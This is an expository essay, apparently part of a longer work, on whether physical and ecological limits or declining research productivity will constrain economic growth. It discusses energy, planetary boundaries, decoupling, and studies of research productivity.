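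The model leaves out the silver, copper and land that panels require, and the section of the December 2025 draft that combines coal, gas and solar energy is unfinished. The model is best read as an account of what could happen under certain conditions. In an earlier version of the paper, Lemoine also shows that a society living on wood might never have produced enough to pay the high cost of learning to make solar panels. Coal could have made people rich enough to develop oil, and oil could have made them rich enough to develop solar power, which, unlike coal and oil, they can keep producing.

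### Heat, atoms and value

No source of energy can grow for ever on one planet. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) what would happen if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, which multiplies it by about ten every century. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose extra heat to space only by becoming warmer. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A simple version of the calculation is

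T = 288 × (1 + P/120,000)^(1/4)

Here T is the average surface temperature, in kelvins (288 K is 15°C), P is the power people use, in trillions of watts, and 120,000 trillion watts is roughly the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

People now use about 20 trillion watts. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, waste heat would warm the Earth's surface by about 0.1°C after one century, 1°C after two and 10°C after three. Water would boil at the surface soon after the fourth. This warming would be separate from the greenhouse effect, so nuclear fusion would not prevent it. Solar panels add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. But after about 380 years of this growth, people would need all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

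Energy use therefore has to stop growing at anything like that rate within a few centuries, unless people move much of it off the planet. Whether output has to stop as well is a separate matter. A surgeon who learns a safer technique may use no more electricity than before, yet patients get something they value more. If energy use stayed constant and output grew by 2% a year for 400 years, each unit of energy would support about 2,750 times as much value as it does today. (How far rich countries have already separated growth from energy use and emissions is a matter of measurement, which belongs with the costs of pollution.)

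In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), Murphy argued that output cannot keep growing indefinitely if energy use does not. If it did, he reasoned, energy would become a vanishingly small share of the economy, until one person could afford to buy all of it. He considered this absurd because everyone needs energy to eat and keep warm.

But energy's share of spending shrinks toward zero only if other things replace energy easily or invention reduces the need for it fast enough. If the elasticity of substitution between energy and other things is 1, the price of energy rises in step with output and its share stays the same. If the elasticity is below 1 and there is no energy-saving invention, the share rises until lack of energy stops growth. So output can keep growing on a fixed energy supply in some economies but not in others, and Murphy's argument does not show which kind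 ours is. Because food, warmth and metals require a minimum amount of energy, growth would have to come increasingly from other things.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, extended the calculation to 8,200 years in *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy grew by 2% a year for that long, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's.

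No law of physics directly forbids this, because value is not a physical substance. A 2% growth rate means that people can buy goods they value 2% more than last year's, measured at the prices they pay. But people have limited time and attention, and it is hard to imagine what could make a life so many times more valuable on a fixed supply of matter. The calculation is a strong reason to expect the growth rate to fall eventually, but it does not show that this will happen in the next few centuries or that growth must end. At 0.02% a year, the economy would be only about five times as large after the same 8,200 years.

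## Resources without a price: climate and ecosystems

People may run short of sinks, the parts of nature that absorb their waste, centuries before waste heat could become a problem. Simon expected rising prices to prompt the discoveries that end a shortage, but a sink can fill up without any price rising. Growth ends this way in World3's pollution runs.

Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each extra tonne does about $190 of damage, or 44 cents per litre of petrol. Unless a government taxes the fuel, the driver pays none of this, and a carmaker that finds a way to prevent the damage can't charge for it.

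The problem is ownership. Californian almond growers pay around $200 to rent a hive of honeybees for the spring blossom, so beekeepers have a reason to keep more bees. Nobody owns the wild bees in the same orchard, so a farmer whose pesticide kills these bees doesn't have to compensate the neighbours, who in turn don't pay a farmer for planting a hedgerow for the bees.

New knowledge about minerals can worsen a shortage of sinks. New methods of extracting oil, for example, add to a supply of fossil fuels that is already far larger than the atmosphere can safely take. Burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would release roughly 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), people can emit only another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C.

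### Nine boundaries

In 2009 a group of scientists proposed nine "planetary boundaries", limits on how far people can safely disturb processes such as the climate and the nitrogen cycle. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany now checks them every year. PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) reports that people have crossed seven of the nine. All seven are at their worst recorded values (Thompson, 2026, *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*).

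For each process, researchers choose one or two quantities to measure. They estimate a range over which the risk of serious damage rises, then place the boundary at the cautious end and a "high-risk line" at the other. Their benchmark is the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly stable climate in which people developed farming. They also use computer models, evidence about tipping points and expert judgement. The table gives some of the values from *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025).

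| What researchers measure | Boundary | High-risk line | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| Extra heating caused by people (watts per square metre) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.97 |
| Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Nitrogen taken from the air for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| Forest remaining, as a share of the original area | 75% | 54% | 59% |
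| Aragonite saturation of surface seawater (lower is more acidic) | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| Ozone overhead (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 |

*Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that the 2026 assessment places climate, living nature, nutrient flows and synthetic chemicals in the high-risk zone. Forests, fresh water and ocean acidity are past their boundaries but not in the high-risk zone.

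The sinks may also be weakening. Land and oceans have absorbed more than half of the greenhouse gases people have emitted over the past 150 years, but the land absorbed much less than usual during the hot, dry El Niño conditions of 2023 and 2024. If absorption stayed that low, the same emissions would warm the planet faster. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the land sink rebounded to a record high in 2025, so those two years do not establish a lasting decline.

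### Objections to the boundaries

Many critics accept that the damage is real but doubt that it has a global limit. In 2012 Linus Blomqvist, Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger of the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological solutions, argued that six of the nine processes have no known planetary threshold. Surplus nitrogen, for example, kills fish in particular rivers and bays, while many African farmers need more fertiliser than they can get, so one cannot tell from a world total where using less would help.

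Some conservation scientists also object to setting a planetary boundary for biodiversity. In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018), José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm found no good evidence that ecosystems worldwide collapse once the extinction rate passes some threshold. They feared that naming a safe level of loss would encourage governments to permit damage up to that level.

Defenders reply that a boundary marks rising risk, not a point of abrupt change. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 assessment, compares crossing one to having high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but not certain. For the climate, this answers the complaint about thresholds, because the dangers of higher greenhouse gas concentrations are well understood. It is less convincing for synthetic chemicals, where the boundary is zero release of any that haven't been adequately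 tested for safety. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* points out that this boundary, unlike the others, allows no risk, so it cannot show whether the danger is growing or shrinking.

The number of planetary boundaries counted as crossed also depends on where researchers set them. The ocean acidification boundary is 80% of the estimated preindustrial level of aragonite saturation, which falls as seawater becomes more acidic. In 2025 researchers raised that estimate, which moved the boundary from 2.75 to 2.86. The ocean was at 2.84, below the new boundary but above the old one. The oceans are becoming more acidic regardless of where the boundary is set, but the count of seven crossed boundaries out of nine partly reflects the revised estimate.

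None of the planetary boundaries measures economic output. People take 2.7 times as much nitrogen from the air as the boundary allows, and fertiliser made from it helps to feed about half the world. Incomes have risen while people crossed one boundary after another. Either the boundaries do not yet limit growth, or the harm will come later.

### Nature as capital

*The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), a review that the British Treasury commissioned from Partha Dasgupta, who co-wrote one of the 1974 models, argues that growth today can lead to losses later. Dasgupta treats forests, soils and fisheries as natural capital, a stock that yields something useful every year. A fishing village can raise its income for years by catching fish faster than they breed. Its accounts show growth until the catch collapses, because output includes what people produce in a year but does not subtract the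 natural capital they use up.

The Dasgupta Review cites estimates that between 1992 and 2014 the world's produced capital (machines, roads and buildings) per person doubled, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. World population grew by about a third over those years, so the total stock of natural capital fell by about 20%. The rest of the per-person decline came from population growth.

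Dasgupta summarises the problem in an inequality, which in simplified notation is

Ny/e > G

People's yearly demand on nature is Ny/e, where N is population, y is output per person, and e is the output people get from each unit of nature's goods and services, including waste disposal. The Dasgupta Review estimates that this demand is about 1.6 times G, the amount nature regenerates in a year. If output grows by 3% a year and G stays the same, people would have to raise e by about 4.6% a year to bring demand level with G in 30 years. Dasgupta also thinks e has a ceiling, because people depend on nature and can't escape it. A ceiling on e would mean a ceiling on output.

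The figure of 1.6 is weaker than the reasoning behind it. It comes from the "ecological footprint", which converts carbon dioxide emissions into the area of forest needed to absorb them. This hypothetical forest makes up around 60% of the total. Without it, the footprint would be about two-thirds of one Earth, so the figure mostly reflects the climate problem and measures little about soil or wildlife. The ceiling on e is open to the same objection as the argument from entropy, because a physical limit need not be a limit on value.

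The Dasgupta Review does not rely on people becoming poorer to solve the problem. It estimates that governments spend $4 trillion to $6 trillion a year on subsidies that damage nature, including those for fossil fuels, water and farming. These subsidies push the price of using nature below zero, and removing them would give people a reason to use less of it.

### Redirecting invention

Governments can put a price on sinks that have none, and Simon's mechanism may then start to work. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous (2012) modelled this in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. Producers in their model use a dirty input, such as coal power, and a clean one, such as solar power. Scientists choose to improve whichever pays better.

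The less advanced technology's output sells for a higher price, which attracts some scientists to work on it. But the more advanced technology has a larger market and more past discoveries to build on. If producers can easily switch between the two technologies' outputs, these advantages outweigh the higher price. Scientists then keep improving coal technology because it is already ahead, and pollution rises until it causes a disaster.

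A tax on the dirty input cuts pollution now, while a subsidy for clean research addresses a separate problem, which is that inventors earn nothing from what later inventors learn from them. Using both costs less than using a very high tax alone. Once clean technology overtakes dirty technology, scientists prefer to work on it even without a subsidy. Delaying these policies is expensive because it gives dirty technology a longer lead.

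Whether the government can then withdraw from the market altogether depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between the clean and dirty inputs. Growth makes people want more of both, while cheaper clean inputs lead them to replace dirty ones. If machines earn a third of the income in each industry, the long-run balance without any policy is

growth of dirty output = (1 − 2ε/3) × growth of clean technology

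| Elasticity (ε) | Dirty output if clean technology improves 2% a year | Policy needed to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Falls 2% a year | Temporary |
| 2 | Falls 0.7% a year | Temporary |
| 1.5 | Levels off | Borderline |
| 1.2 | Grows 0.4% a year | Permanent |

If the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs is below 1, only an end to growth prevents disaster. A temporary policy can prevent it only if the elasticity is above 1.5, a stricter condition than the one for doing without a scarce mineral.

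Chris Papageorgiou, Marianne Saam and Patrick Schulte (2017) estimated an elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy of about 2 for electricity generation and nearly 3 for other industries. These estimates favour the optimists, but at an elasticity of 2 dirty output takes about a century to halve after the policy ends, so a government worried about the climate would keep its tax for much longer than the minimum. The estimates also come from years when solar and wind provided little power. Replacing the last coal plant may be harder than replacing the first because solar panels produce nothing at night, though cheaper batteries are making it easier.

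Prices seem to redirect research. In a 2016 study of the car industry, Aghion, Hémous and three colleagues found that when fuel became more expensive, carmakers patented more electric and hybrid technology and less combustion-engine technology. Solar panels, which use no fuel, became cheap after governments in Germany, China and elsewhere subsidised them for years.

### Replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone

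Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that Molina and Rowland warned about, were cheap and did not burn, so companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely gave up around 1980. The candidates it had found would have cost more, and without regulation nobody had a reason to buy them. DuPont resumed the work in 1986, when a treaty looked likely.

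Governments adopted that treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987, and every country eventually joined. In 1990 the United States introduced a tax that more than doubled the price of common CFCs. Electronics companies, which had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, learned to wash them with water or solder them in a way that needed no cleaning. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, reports that countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying substances. A fund helps poorer countries pay for the change. In November 2026 governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for its next three years, a tiny sum beside world output. That budget includes $335 million that the fund had not yet spent.

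The atmosphere responds slowly because CFCs last for decades. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world. The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since the early 1990s, according to WMO (2026), while the Ozone Secretariat ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest since 1979 and attributes its size mainly to unusually strong polar winds.

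This is good evidence that people can invent ways to stop filling a sink once they have to pay to use it. However, many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase these down too, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

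The controls have also had to stay in place. After 2012, scientists detected rising emissions of one banned CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers had gone back to it because it was cheaper. Emissions fell again after authorities intervened. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% leaks out. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, by Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), questions that assumption. It projects leakage of 3.6%, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

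Carbon dioxide is a much harder case. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and most users could switch without changing much else. Fossil fuels still provide about four-fifths of the world's energy.

### The record of decoupling

Decoupling is relative if output grows faster than pollution or resource use, and absolute if pollution or resource use falls while output grows. Rich countries can appear to decouple by importing goods made in coal-burning factories abroad, so the fairest figures attribute emissions to the people who buy the goods.

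| Measure | Change | Output over the same period | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 in 32 countries, trade counted, since 2005 | Fell | Grew | Absolute |
| CO2 in 11 rich countries, trade counted, 2013–2019 | Fell 1.6% a year on average | Grew | Absolute |
| World CO2, including deforestation, 2016–2025 | Grew 0.3% a year | Grew nearly 3% a year | Relative |
| World material extraction, 1970–2024 | Rose about 3.5-fold | Rose about fivefold | Relative |
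| World material extraction, 2000–2024 | Roughly doubled | Roughly doubled | Little or none |

The first row comes from a 2021 analysis by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, and it refutes the claim that growth always raises emissions. The second comes from *Is Green Growth Happening?* by Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel (2023), which found absolute decoupling in only 11 of 36 high-income countries. They calculated that at the pace of those years, the 11 would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. This shows that past cuts were far too slow, but it doesn't rule out faster ones, because better technology could change the pace.

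The Global Carbon Project expects global fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, and attributes much of the dip to the oil shock from the Iran conflict. Emissions from fires and forest damage in south-east Asia more than cancel out the fall, taking total emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, which is better evidence of progress than the fall in fossil emissions.

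The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* puts material extraction at about 107 billion tonnes a year. Its figures offer optimists little support, but tonnage is a crude measure of damage. About half the total is sand, gravel and similar minerals, and a tonne of gravel does much less harm than a tonne of coal.

Even absolute decoupling is not enough for carbon dioxide, because the gas accumulates in the atmosphere. If emissions fell in a straight line from today's level, they would have to reach zero in about seven years to stay within the 150 billion tonnes that can still be emitted while limiting warming to 1.5°C. The United Nations acknowledged in September 2026 that the world will miss that target. Even a slower decline of 5% a year, with output growing by 3%, would require emissions per unit of output to fall by almost 8% a year. Over the past decade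 they fell by 2–3% a year.

The case for knowledge would be much stronger if world emissions fell by several per cent a year for a decade or more while output per person grew, without a war or recession to explain the fall. Extinctions, forest loss and nitrogen pollution would also have to fall, because otherwise people might be moving the damage from one sink to another, as they did with HFCs. The case for limits would be stronger if emissions stopped falling in countries that had taxed carbon heavily and paid for clean research over many years, or if failed harvests, heat and lost ecosystems lowered output per person despite continuing invention. Rising emissions in countries that charge nothing for them don't settle the question, because both sides expect people to overuse a free sink.

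## Are ideas getting harder to find?

A price on pollution gives people a reason to invent cleaner technology, but inventing it may still take a lot of research. If each improvement takes more research than the last, progress keeps getting more expensive under any policy.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while technology was improving no faster than before. Most critics accept that pattern but disagree about the cause. Researchers may be finding fewer useful ideas for their effort, or they may be finding as many as ever while the economy gets less growth from them.

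### Research effort and research productivity

The study treats the growth rate of technology as research effort multiplied by research productivity. If 1,000 researchers improve a product by 5% a year, and it later takes 2,000 to achieve the same 5%, research productivity has halved.

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a skilled worker. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, even if laboratories spent some of it on equipment. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate for the OECD, Clancy gives the example of an industry that spent $20 million on research when scientists earned $20,000, which is an effort of 1,000 researchers. If spending and salaries both quadruple, the effort is still 1,000.

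If research spending were corrected only for inflation, an unchanged team would seem to be growing and becoming less productive, because scientists' pay rises faster than prices in a growing economy. Dividing spending by wages avoids this and also gives less weight to weaker researchers, because employers pay them less.

### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. By 2014, research effort had risen 18-fold while the pace of doubling had stayed about the same, so research productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. The fall ranges from a factor of 8 with a narrower definition of chip research to a factor of 26 with a broader one.

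The study includes companies such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor because omitting the early research of firms that later disappeared would exaggerate the decline in research productivity. Looking at Intel alone would be misleading. Its research productivity appears to fall 347-fold, largely because it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on raising those yields grew much faster, though how much faster depends on whether one counts only work on better seeds or also work on pests and weeds.

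Bloom and colleagues found that the number of new drugs American regulators approved each year showed little trend while research effort rose ninefold. They also estimated the years of life gained from falling death rates and divided them by the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, the gain per trial fell from more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over 1 year by 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder.

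| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with pest and weed research | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | Fell 12-fold |
| Wheat yields, with pest and weed research | 1969–2009 | 2-fold | Fell 3.8-fold |
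| Cotton yields, with pest and weed research | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose about 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | Fell 5-fold |
| Heart disease deaths, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | Fell 25-fold |
| Sales of 469 listed companies | Three decades | 3.8-fold | Fell 9.2-fold |

The company figures, from the 2017 version of the study, cover many more industries than the case studies but are weaker evidence, because sales can also grow when a firm enters a new market or advertises well. In addition, companies often list their shares after a period of fast growth and then slow down as they mature. This slowdown would look like falling research productivity even if ideas were not getting harder to find.

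The research productivity of chips fell quickly because chips improved so much. Each 1% improvement in chips lowered research productivity by only about 0.2%, the smallest drop of any case measured, compared with 3.4% for each 1% improvement in technology across the whole economy. The industry kept adding researchers because better chips were useful almost everywhere.

### Why research productivity halves every 13 years

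Suppose 1,000 researchers raise technology by 2% a year, and research effort doubles every 13 years while growth stays at 2%.

| Year | Researchers | Growth of technology | Growth per 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 13 | 2,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 26 | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 39 | 8,000 | 2% | 0.25% |

In the United States, research effort grew by about 4.3% a year from the 1930s, doubling every 16 years. If total factor productivity, the usual measure of technology, had grown at a steady rate, research productivity would have halved every 16 years too. But total factor productivity grew more slowly at the end of the period than at the start, so research productivity fell 41-fold, halving roughly every 13 years. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and the slowdown in growth for the remaining factor of less than two.

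If research productivity continued to halve at that rate, keeping growth constant for another century would take about 200 times as much research effort. In Jones's equation for the production of ideas, the American figures correspond to a φ of about −2.4. If research effort instead stayed constant, technology growth that began at 1.5% a year would fall to about 0.25% after a century.

The measure of research effort for the whole economy is crude. It comes from national accounts that count spending on software, books and films along with research, and it leaves out foreign research that Americans use. Bloom and colleagues' main figures also don't adjust for duplicated research, but they calculate that halving the growth of effort to correct for this would still leave a clear downward trend in research productivity.

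### Easy finds, long training and great inventions

The simplest explanation for the decline is that people make the easiest discoveries first. Past success also raises the standard new work has to meet. A new painkiller, for instance, has to improve on aspirin and the others already on sale, most of which are cheap.

In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who wrote the equation) proposed another explanation, which he called the burden of knowledge. Each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add to earlier findings. Researchers can study for longer, or they can specialise and work in teams with people who know the rest. Benjamin Jones found signs of both, as inventors were getting older when they received their first patent and research teams were getting larger.

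If people start research at 30 instead of 25 and retire at 65, they lose an eighth of their research careers, so later starts can explain only a small part of a 41-fold decline. Specialisation may slow research more, because a chemist who knows little biology can miss a connection that someone with broader training would have seen. The amount researchers must learn can also fall, because a good theory can replace many separate facts. Students now learn calculus in a year or two, although mathematicians took centuries to develop it.

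Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, puts more weight on the impact of inventions than on the effort behind them. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century after 1870 was special because electric light, running water, the car, the telephone and modern medicine changed almost every part of life. Many of these changes can happen only once. A household that no longer carries water from a well cannot save that labour again. Gordon estimates that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, but only about 0.6% between 1970 and 2014, with a temporary revival around 2000 as businesses adopted computers and the internet.

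Gordon makes a good case that those inventions raised living standards more than later ones had by 2014. Inferring that nothing as important will follow is harder, because every great invention arrives only once and people could have said the same of steam power. Mokyr, the historian of useful knowledge, expects better scientific instruments and new combinations of old ideas to keep producing breakthroughs. Both are extrapolating, and we can't tell from a list of past inventions how many large ones remain.

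The decline could also come from the way people organise research. Clancy's review lists several possible causes: companies do less basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and scientists have learned to pursue topics that will earn citations. Bloom and colleagues add that established firms may do more research just to protect their markets. Better institutions could reverse any of these. But other economists have found the same decline among firms in China and Germany, so purely American causes are unlikely to explain all of it.

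### Does a constant improvement count as a decline?

Clancy reports that American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields started at around 100 bushels and ended near 150, annual growth fell from 1.5% to 1%. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, research productivity declined by a third. Some critics say it did not decline, because the same effort kept adding the same amount of corn.

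The disagreement is partly about wording, and Bloom and colleagues write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. Their definition is the right one for judging whether a fixed number of researchers can keep incomes growing by 2% a year, but the critics' is better for judging whether a fixed number can keep making people richer, since constant gains keep adding up even as the percentage shrinks. In the medical cases, research seems to be getting less productive by either definition, because the study measures drugs and years of life there instead of percentage gains.

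Another objection is that progress comes mainly from new technologies, such as cars replacing horses, rather than from improvements to old ones. If researchers keep moving from exhausted fields to fresh ones, research productivity could fall within every field without falling overall. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, found this kind of turnover in economics. They sorted about 300,000 article abstracts from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of articles rose, peaked and then fell, while new topics took its place and the total number of articles kept growing.

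But article counts don't measure how much economists learned. The number of authors in the sample also grew faster than the number of articles, at 4.7% a year compared with 3.2%. Aghion and colleagues attribute this to authors publishing more of their work in journals outside the sample, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that each author produces less.

Medicine provides a more direct test of the objection. Antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy are separate technologies, but years of life saved measure the benefit of all of them, and the number of trials needed to save each year of life still rose. National figures for total factor productivity should also capture the benefit of entirely new industries, and they show the steep decline already described. But these figures depend on much more than technology. Clancy cites work that attributes part of the slowdown since 2000 to people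 spending more on services and moving less often for work.

### Patents per dollar of research

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from the growth that follows. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) instead measure the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. They matched patents to US Census records of almost all private nonfarm employers from 1977 to 2021.

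Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. The increase would probably have been larger if R&D spending had been divided by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, because skilled workers' pay rose faster than prices. When a firm raised its R&D by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.5% in the late 1970s and by almost 5% in the 2010s.

Earlier studies found fewer patents per dollar, but many looked only at manufacturers or companies listed on the stock market. Fort and colleagues also found a decline among listed companies, but those companies' share of American patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share of the most original patents fell from 73% to 12%. Much invention had moved to other firms, such as software companies, which the older samples partly missed.

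Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and they take out some patents mainly to obstruct competitors. Patent rules also change. In 1982 the United States created a specialised appeals court that proved friendlier to patent holders, and software became easier to patent in the 1990s. A rise in patents per dollar could therefore reflect legal changes and patenting strategy as well as new ideas.

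Fort and colleagues tried to account for this by counting citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Per dollar of R&D, both measures were higher at the end of the period than at the start, though breakthroughs surged during the rise of personal computers and the internet and then fell. The average number of patents per firm did decline after adjusting for each firm's R&D spending, but most of the study's other measures showed no such trend.

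Even if every patent were equally valuable, patents per researcher could rise during the decline that Bloom and colleagues describe.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| New patents per researcher each year | 5 | 7.5 |
| New patents each year | 50,000 | 225,000 |
| Existing patents | 1 million | 4 million |
| Growth in the number of patents | 5% | 5.6% |
| Growth per 10,000 researchers | 5% | 1.9% |

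In the example, each researcher produces 50% more patents, but research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it falls by more than 60%, because each new patent adds proportionally less to a larger stock. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents a year need not make the stock grow faster, but add that the stock of American patents did grow faster over the period they studied. The stock's growth rate also rises in the example, but by proportionally less than the number of researchers, which triples.

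The patent record is good evidence that laboratories are not running out of things to invent, but it does not show that a constant number of researchers could sustain a constant growth rate.

### From ideas to growth

If firms are still producing ideas, the economy may be making less of them. Fort and colleagues found that firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link became stronger. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's patents over five years went with an extra 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker in 1977–1982, and an extra 3.7 points in 2012–2017. If patents had become trivial, the link should have weakened. (It may not be entirely causal, since a firm that is growing for other reasons can afford more patents.)

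The decline was in the growth that patents did not explain, which rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its level in the late 1970s. Between 2007 and 2012, for example, patenting firms' total sales fell by about 6%, although their new patents alone would have predicted a 2% rise.

An article in the magazine Asterisk blames markets for slower productivity growth. Suppose one firm makes 200 units per worker, another makes 100, and each employs half the workers. Average output is 150 units per worker. If the better firm's share of workers falls to 40%, the average drops to 140, even though neither firm has become less productive. The article cites a study of Census data in which American firms kept improving at their usual rate while less productive firms gained market share. It also cites evidence that firms behind their industry's leader became slower to catch up. Leaders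 may be using their market power to hold rivals back, or regulation may be protecting the leaders, but the article acknowledges that the cause is unknown.

This plausibly explains part of the slowdown since about 2000, but it is much less convincing for the whole decline since the 1930s. If research productivity had stayed constant, a 23-fold rise in effort should have made technology grow 23 times as fast. For this to explain the whole decline, markets would have to be wasting more than 95% of that potential gain. It also doesn't explain the record for chips, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on which firms gain customers.

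The growth that patents leave unexplained also includes whatever firms learn from one another's ideas. Fort and colleagues suggest that these spillovers may have weakened, but their data can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Firms may have become better at keeping rivals from using what they know, which would be a failure of markets. The average patent may also contain less that is useful to anyone else, which would be a decline in the ideas themselves.

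Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, offer a different account, based on Census data for American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They found that an extra dollar of R&D raised a firm's output by much more than it used to. But competitors' research had also become more effective, so each innovation became obsolete sooner. Suppose a firm spends $100 million a year on research. If its stock of knowledge loses 15% of its value each year, the stock settles at about $670 million, compared with about $330 million if it loses 30%. The firm can therefore earn more from each dollar of useful knowledge and still make little progress.

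However, society may still gain when a firm's product becomes obsolete, because the replacement is usually better. Firms also earn part of their return on R&D by taking customers from competitors, as in Aghion and Howitt's model of creative destruction. The results of Ando and colleagues are therefore better evidence that research is still profitable for firms than that it yields as much new knowledge as before.

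### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

In January 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents had become steadily less "disruptive". They used an index based on citations, because later authors tend to cite a paper without its sources if it replaces older work, but tend to cite both if it builds on that work.

Suppose ten later papers cite a study or its sources. Six cite only the study, two cite both, and two cite only the sources. The study's disruption index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across 45 million papers, the average index fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and the average for patents fell similarly from 1980. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so the average fell because the number of less disruptive works grew.

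Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that data errors caused most of the decline. If a database fails to record a paper's references, no later paper can appear to cite them, and the paper gets a perfect score of 1 on the index as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common in older records, which makes old papers look more disruptive than they were. Park and his co-authors replied that the index still fell significantly when they used their critics' preferred data and left out works with no recorded references.

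Alexander Petersen and colleagues object to the index itself. Reference lists have become much longer. If a paper has 50 references rather than 5, an author who cites it is more likely to cite at least one of those references too. This lowers the index, so the index can fall just because citation habits have changed.

These objections leave the size of the decline very uncertain. Even a real decline would not show that ideas are harder to find, because work that builds on earlier results can be extremely useful. Improvements to solar panels, for example, have mattered a great deal without overturning the physics behind them.

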